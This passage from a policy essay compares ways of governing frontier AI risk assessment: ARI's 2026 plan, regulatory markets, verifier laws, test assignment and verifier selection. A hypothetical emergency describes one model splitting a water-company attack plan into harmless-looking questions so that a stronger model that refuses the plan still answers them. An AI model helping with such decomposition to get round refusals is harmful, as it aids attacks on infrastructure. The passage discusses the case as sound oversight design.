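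| CVSS and CVE | Tens of thousands of flaws a year | Thousands of software makers | New flaws every day, of mostly familiar kinds |
| Frontier AI | Tests and some incidents, but no catastrophe | A dozen or so developers | New abilities within months |

Opinions differ on which industries are worth copying. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists four features of AI risk: it changes quickly, often involves an adversary, takes many forms and falls on society instead of the company that caused it. It therefore recommends finance, cybersecurity, and general corporate and environmental risk management, but not nuclear power, because nuclear technology changes slowly. Behrens and Özcan agree that no industry matches AI in every important respect, but they include nuclear power because its accidents can be irreversible and cross borders.

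Finance is the better guide to scheduling revisions, and nuclear power, despite its slow pace, is a closer match for estimating rare disasters and checking the estimates. A trading firm can lose millions in seconds, but that is a familiar kind of loss, and the firm's risk model already covers falling prices, whereas a frontier model may gain an ability that no scenario includes.

These four cases are also all methods that people adopted. Industries have probably tried other shared methods that nobody used, and those are much harder to find and study. Each of the four had help with adoption. Brokers need FINRA membership to do business, banks have to agree with their trading partners, nuclear operators get quicker reviews if they use the shared method, and security teams can't discuss a flaw without a name for it.

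Frontier AI also has to do this earlier than most industries did. Behrens and Özcan point out that several high-risk industries adopted risk limits surprisingly late, often only after an accident harmed the public. The United States passed its safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam.

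## Can ownership be divided among several bodies?

The custodian's seven jobs require different strengths. Guarding the secret tests requires good security, interpreting a threshold requires authority that developers and the public accept, and replacing outdated tests mostly requires speed. Few organizations have all three, so several recent proposals and laws give different jobs to different bodies.

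### Four ways to divide the work

Ownership could be divided by splitting the method into a stable core and a technical annex. The core would contain the counting rule, the thresholds and the reporting format, and a public body might revise it every year or two. The annex would contain the tests and default figures, which a technical team could change every quarter. The line between them is hard to draw because changing a default, such as the share of misuse that safeguards stop, can reverse a verdict. If a change would reverse a past verdict, the technical team would therefore have to refer it to the public body.

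Private experts could instead draft the whole method and a public body could approve it, as the US nuclear regulator does with the engineering societies' standard. The government then needs enough experts to judge the text, but not enough to write it. However, the drafters decide what the government judges. A regulator that can only approve or reject the text may accept a weak counting rule because it would otherwise have none. It has more bargaining power if it can approve the text with its own changes.

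In the reverse arrangement, a public body writes the standards and private verifiers check developers against them. Most recent American proposals lean this way, although lawmakers have sometimes created verifiers before anyone had written the standards.

Several private bodies could each own a competing method, while a government decides what every method must achieve. This would keep everyone from depending on one group's assumptions, but someone would still have to judge whether each method was good enough.

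### ARI's proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a detailed plan for public standards, in August 2026. The plan would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

A federal regulator would start by setting minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. The law would list five subjects: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyber attacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The regulator could add subjects but not summarily remove one. Developers, CAISI and independent researchers would contribute evidence, but only the regulator would decide what goes into the standards.

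Each developer would then publish a framework that met the standards. For every subject, the developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results would make it act, and when it would notify the government. It would also have to state the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model.

Examiners would check whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. ARI would let private verifiers help check compliance, but would always leave the judgement about adequacy to the government, because that judgement shapes the next set of standards.

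Verifiers would take on work in three phases. At first, government examiners would do all of it, since ARI thinks there is no healthy market for verification yet. Once an official certified that enough qualified verifiers existed for a subject, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Government examiners would still do a share of the work in every subject, so they could repeat a verifier's tests and take over if the market failed.

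Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, including the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person had examined. They would have to report any major change within four business days of discovering it.

The regulator would use these reports and the combined examination findings when it next revised the standards. If an examiner found an imminent danger that the standards didn't cover, the government could act sooner under emergency powers. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

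ARI's plan would keep developers from weakening their own promises, because the regulator could not accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. But the plan doesn't include a way to measure that margin. Each developer would still write its own tests and thresholds, so two developers could use different counting rules. The regulator could, and probably would have to, put a single counting rule in the standards, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a revision had made people safer.

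In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose dividing power further. Those who set the rules would not apply them, and the body that approves verifiers would not test models itself. ARI would allow one regulator to do all of these jobs. It argues that examiners who stop testing models will eventually be unable to tell whether a verifier has tested a model well.

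ARI has the better argument while qualified people are scarce, and Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies in their own design don't exist yet. But with a single regulator, a new administration that disliked the standards could weaken the examinations and the approval of verifiers at the same time.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would leave much more to private bodies. They first made their proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each company would buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would write the detailed requirements.

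The private regulators would compete for customers, but not by offering weaker protection, because to keep its licence each would have to show that it achieved the outcomes the government sets. For banks, one outcome might be a minimum level of consumer access to credit. A private regulator could try any method of reaching it, and the government could check the result using lending records.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* builds on this idea and predicts that AI agents will let small private organizations do far more regulatory work than they can now. Competition among these organizations would help show which new ways of governing AI are effective.

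When the risk is catastrophic, the result is much harder to check, because disasters are so rare that a government waiting for one could license a bad regulator for years. If the government relied on risk estimates instead, it would need its own method to check whether each regulator had calculated them properly.

So a regulatory market would still need some shared method, at least for deciding who gets a licence. The government could ask every applicant to assess the same ten past models, including three that experts agreed were unsafe to release, and reject any applicant that judged any of those three safe to release. This would catch very lenient methods but be less useful against new dangers, and applicants could design their methods around the known cases.

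*Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which AI companies choose among private regulators, and warns governments against rewarding those regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. It recommends paying them by default and withholding the reward if they miss something they should have caught. The government would then need its own capable testers to find what the regulators missed.

### Which body should write which test?

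A government can also divide the work test by test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers four arrangements: a government institute writes a test alone, writes it with hired experts, funds an outside group to write it, or leaves it to the developers.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine evaluation systems in other industries. It found that public bodies, or private bodies appointed by governments, tended to be more involved where the risks were high and the information was sensitive.

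The abstract of the 2025 paper promises nine criteria, but the text lists eight. Four concern the risk:

- the expertise needed
- whether the work requires classified information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how important it is that the author has the right incentives.

The other four concern the testing technique, namely how much access to the model it requires, what it costs, what technical skills it takes and how easily an outsider could verify that the test works.

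Thurnherr and colleagues use the criteria in two steps. They first rule out any body that lacks the skills, clearance, access or money. They then ask which remaining body would be quickest and whether it is independent enough for the risk. If it isn't, they ask whether a public body could detect a bad test. They apply these steps to three examples.

| What the test measures | Who should write it | Main reason |
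|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon | A government institute | The work may need classified information and deep access to the model |
| Whether a model helps people make biological weapons with information that is already public | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers | The work needs rare expertise but probably no secrets |
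| Whether someone using a model's ordinary interface can get help with cyber attacks | Outside groups with public funding, and possibly developers | Experts work both inside and outside government, and the test needs little special access |

The results are sensible, but the criteria have no weights. If a developer could write an urgent test in two weeks and an institute would need four months, one official might choose the developer and another might wait for the institute. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer write a temporary test while the institute prepared a replacement, provided that outsiders could check the temporary one.

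The same questions can help assign other parts of the method. Writing a counting rule requires no classified information or access to a model, and outsiders can check the arithmetic, so many groups could write one. Because the rule can decide whether a developer may release a product, independence matters far more than speed. Estimating the number of attackers is different because an intelligence agency may have information that nobody else can see.

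### What the new laws leave open

American lawmakers have begun to create private verifiers, often under the name "independent verification organizations". The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo an assessment? | Who chooses the yardstick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | No | State law sets what compliance audits cover; verifiers bring their own methods |
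| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No common method or body to designate auditors |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards |

California's two laws create two levels of recognition. AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

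SB 813 offers a higher, voluntary level. A state agency can designate an organization that shows expertise, independence and documented methods. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. Mondaq reports that his order also considers placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

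These rules define the auditor in much more detail than the standard the auditor would apply. SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework, so an auditor checking compliance with the law would mostly be checking whether the developer kept its own promises.

An earlier version of SB 813 could have changed this. EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* describes a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials who would have written voluntary standards. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that auditors could also have assessed models against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California seems to have kept the verifiers but dropped the commission, which might have given them a common standard.

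Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but they list no authority that decides which auditors qualify. Two developers could therefore both comply while hiring auditors who disagree about what makes a good risk assessment.

The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest to combining public standards with private verifiers. The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, and its centre, CAISI, would develop the standards. CAISI could write a shared counting rule as part of that work, but it would need help because of its small budget and changing mandate.

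If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more favourable. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

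### An emergency, day by day

A hypothetical case shows how divided ownership could work in an emergency. On day 0, a tester at a research group finds that two developers' AI models can together produce a plan for attacking a water company that neither would produce alone. The more powerful model refuses to plan the attack but will answer technical questions that look harmless. The weaker model will write the plan and send the powerful model those questions. Both models passed their assessments because the method tests each model by itself.

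The tester reports the finding in confidence to the custodian's technical team and both developers. Over the next two days, a second research group repeats the experiment. The developers run it on unreleased models that outsiders can't access, and the British institute runs it with its own tools. Developers can correct factual mistakes at this stage but have no vote on what happens next.

On day 3, the technical team issues a temporary rule. Before releasing its next model, every developer must test it in combination with at least two others and describe the results. The rule doesn't change the risk tolerance, and it sets no numerical threshold because nobody knows how often such an attack would succeed. The team can act this quickly because it is only requiring a test.

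By day 30, the team publishes its reasons, including what the tester found, which results other groups reproduced and how it answered the developers' objections. It leaves out the instructions that made the attack work. Suppose one developer has shown that the attack fails when each account can ask only a limited number of related questions. The team could then exempt models with that limit, and researchers could check whether attackers can get around it by opening several accounts.

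A public body hears evidence over the next 60 days. Researchers roughly estimate how often the attack would succeed. Institutes in other countries report whether they got the same results and whether they plan to require the same test. The institutes' evidence is valuable because they don't depend on the custodian, but they can't vote on another country's rule.

By day 90 the public body must hold a recorded vote on whether to ratify the rule, amend it or let it lapse. If it does nothing, the rule lapses.

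ARI's emergency powers cover the case where someone is about to carry out the attack and a testing rule would be too weak. Senior officials could order a developer to withdraw a model immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The shorter limit is reasonable because withdrawing a model can cost a developer far more than running an extra test.

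### More vetoes, less responsibility

Every body that must approve a change can block it. Suppose three bodies each approve 80% of good proposals and take 60 days to decide. If they decide independently and one after another, only 51% of good proposals will pass, and those will take six months.

The custodian could reduce the delay by giving each kind of change a single approver and letting the other bodies advise. Routine changes, such as replacing a test that every model passes, could take effect automatically if the approver missed a deadline, but a busy public body might then let a bad test through without reading it. Emergency rules should still lapse by default.

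Dividing ownership can also make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a model passed its assessment and someone then used it to cause a disaster, the standards body could blame the verifier's tests. The verifier could reply that it had followed the standard, and the regulator could say that it had relied on both.

Each body could instead sign a specific part of the final report. The standards body would answer for the counting rule, the verifier for its tests, and the regulator for its decision to accept the result. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that verifiers state which version of a system they tested, under what conditions, and what they could not examine. With the work divided this way, there is a risk that nobody looks for problems that fall between two bodies' responsibilities. One body would need a general duty to look for them, and the staff and money to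 do it.

Legal responsibility is harder to settle. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would encourage new verifiers to enter the market, but it would also protect careless ones. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners do the same work, then reduce that protection once the public depends mainly on the verifiers. Verifiers would then need more insurance, and some small ones might leave.

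### Stopping developers from choosing lenient verifiers

Developers have a reason to hire a verifier that rarely finds problems. Banks had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. If one agency refused to give the top rating, a bank could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would give developers six months to hire an outside evaluator, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. This would be quick to set up, but developers would choose their own evaluators.

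The final phase of ARI's plan limits the damage by adding a verifier that the government assigns. Suppose the developer's chosen verifier misses half of all serious problems and the assigned one misses a fifth. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a tenth of the problems. If they use the same tests and assumptions, both could miss as many as a fifth, which is no better than the assigned verifier alone. So the government should look for a verifier that uses different tests and assumptions. A marked disagreement between the two verifiers would trigger a review.

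ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. With a cap of 20%, a verifier that worked only for frontier developers would need at least five clients. There are about a dozen developers, and fewer would meet ARI's thresholds, so a strict cap could mean the market supports only a few verifiers. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market.

Kalkar and colleagues would take the choice of verifier away from developers. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would assign and pay the verifiers. A developer could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Verifiers could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding data.

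Having the fund's administrator assign verifiers is better protection than letting developers choose them, but it costs more and takes longer to set up. It also gives the administrator considerable power. Someone who wanted lenient verification could try to influence the assignments, and a government could punish an unpopular developer by sending it an unusually hostile verifier. Publishing the selection rules and choosing randomly among equally qualified verifiers would make both harder.

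### When countries use different versions

Several countries could adopt the same method and then change it. In the earlier example, the same model would pass in a country that assumed safeguards stop 40% of misuse and fail in one that assumed 30%.

They could avoid this by sharing the counting rule and default figures while setting their own tolerances. If they agreed to use 30%, both would estimate 0.21 successful attacks a year. A country with a tolerance of 0.25 could then allow a model that a neighbour with a tolerance of 0.2 rejected. Developers would need only one assessment, and the disagreement would be about how much risk to accept. But governments would have to give up some control over the defaults, and they might agree only on figures too vague to be useful.

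A country that insisted on a different default could publish its result beside the common one. Developers would have to do a second calculation but might not have to repeat the tests. The version number should show which country's defaults apply, so that a developer can't quote the lower estimate without saying where it came from.

American states could create the same problem within one country. ARI would let a developer satisfy a state requirement by following the federal one if both cover the same conduct and the federal rule is at least as protective. States could still set stricter rules. Someone would have to decide which of two rules was more protective, which would be difficult if each state measured risk in its own way.

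Secret tests are harder to share between countries. The British institute might refuse to give its biology questions to another government, but it could run them on a model and report the score. The other government would not have to write its own questions, but it would have to trust a result it could not fully check. The two institutes could build some of that trust by independently testing a few of the same models each year and comparing the results.
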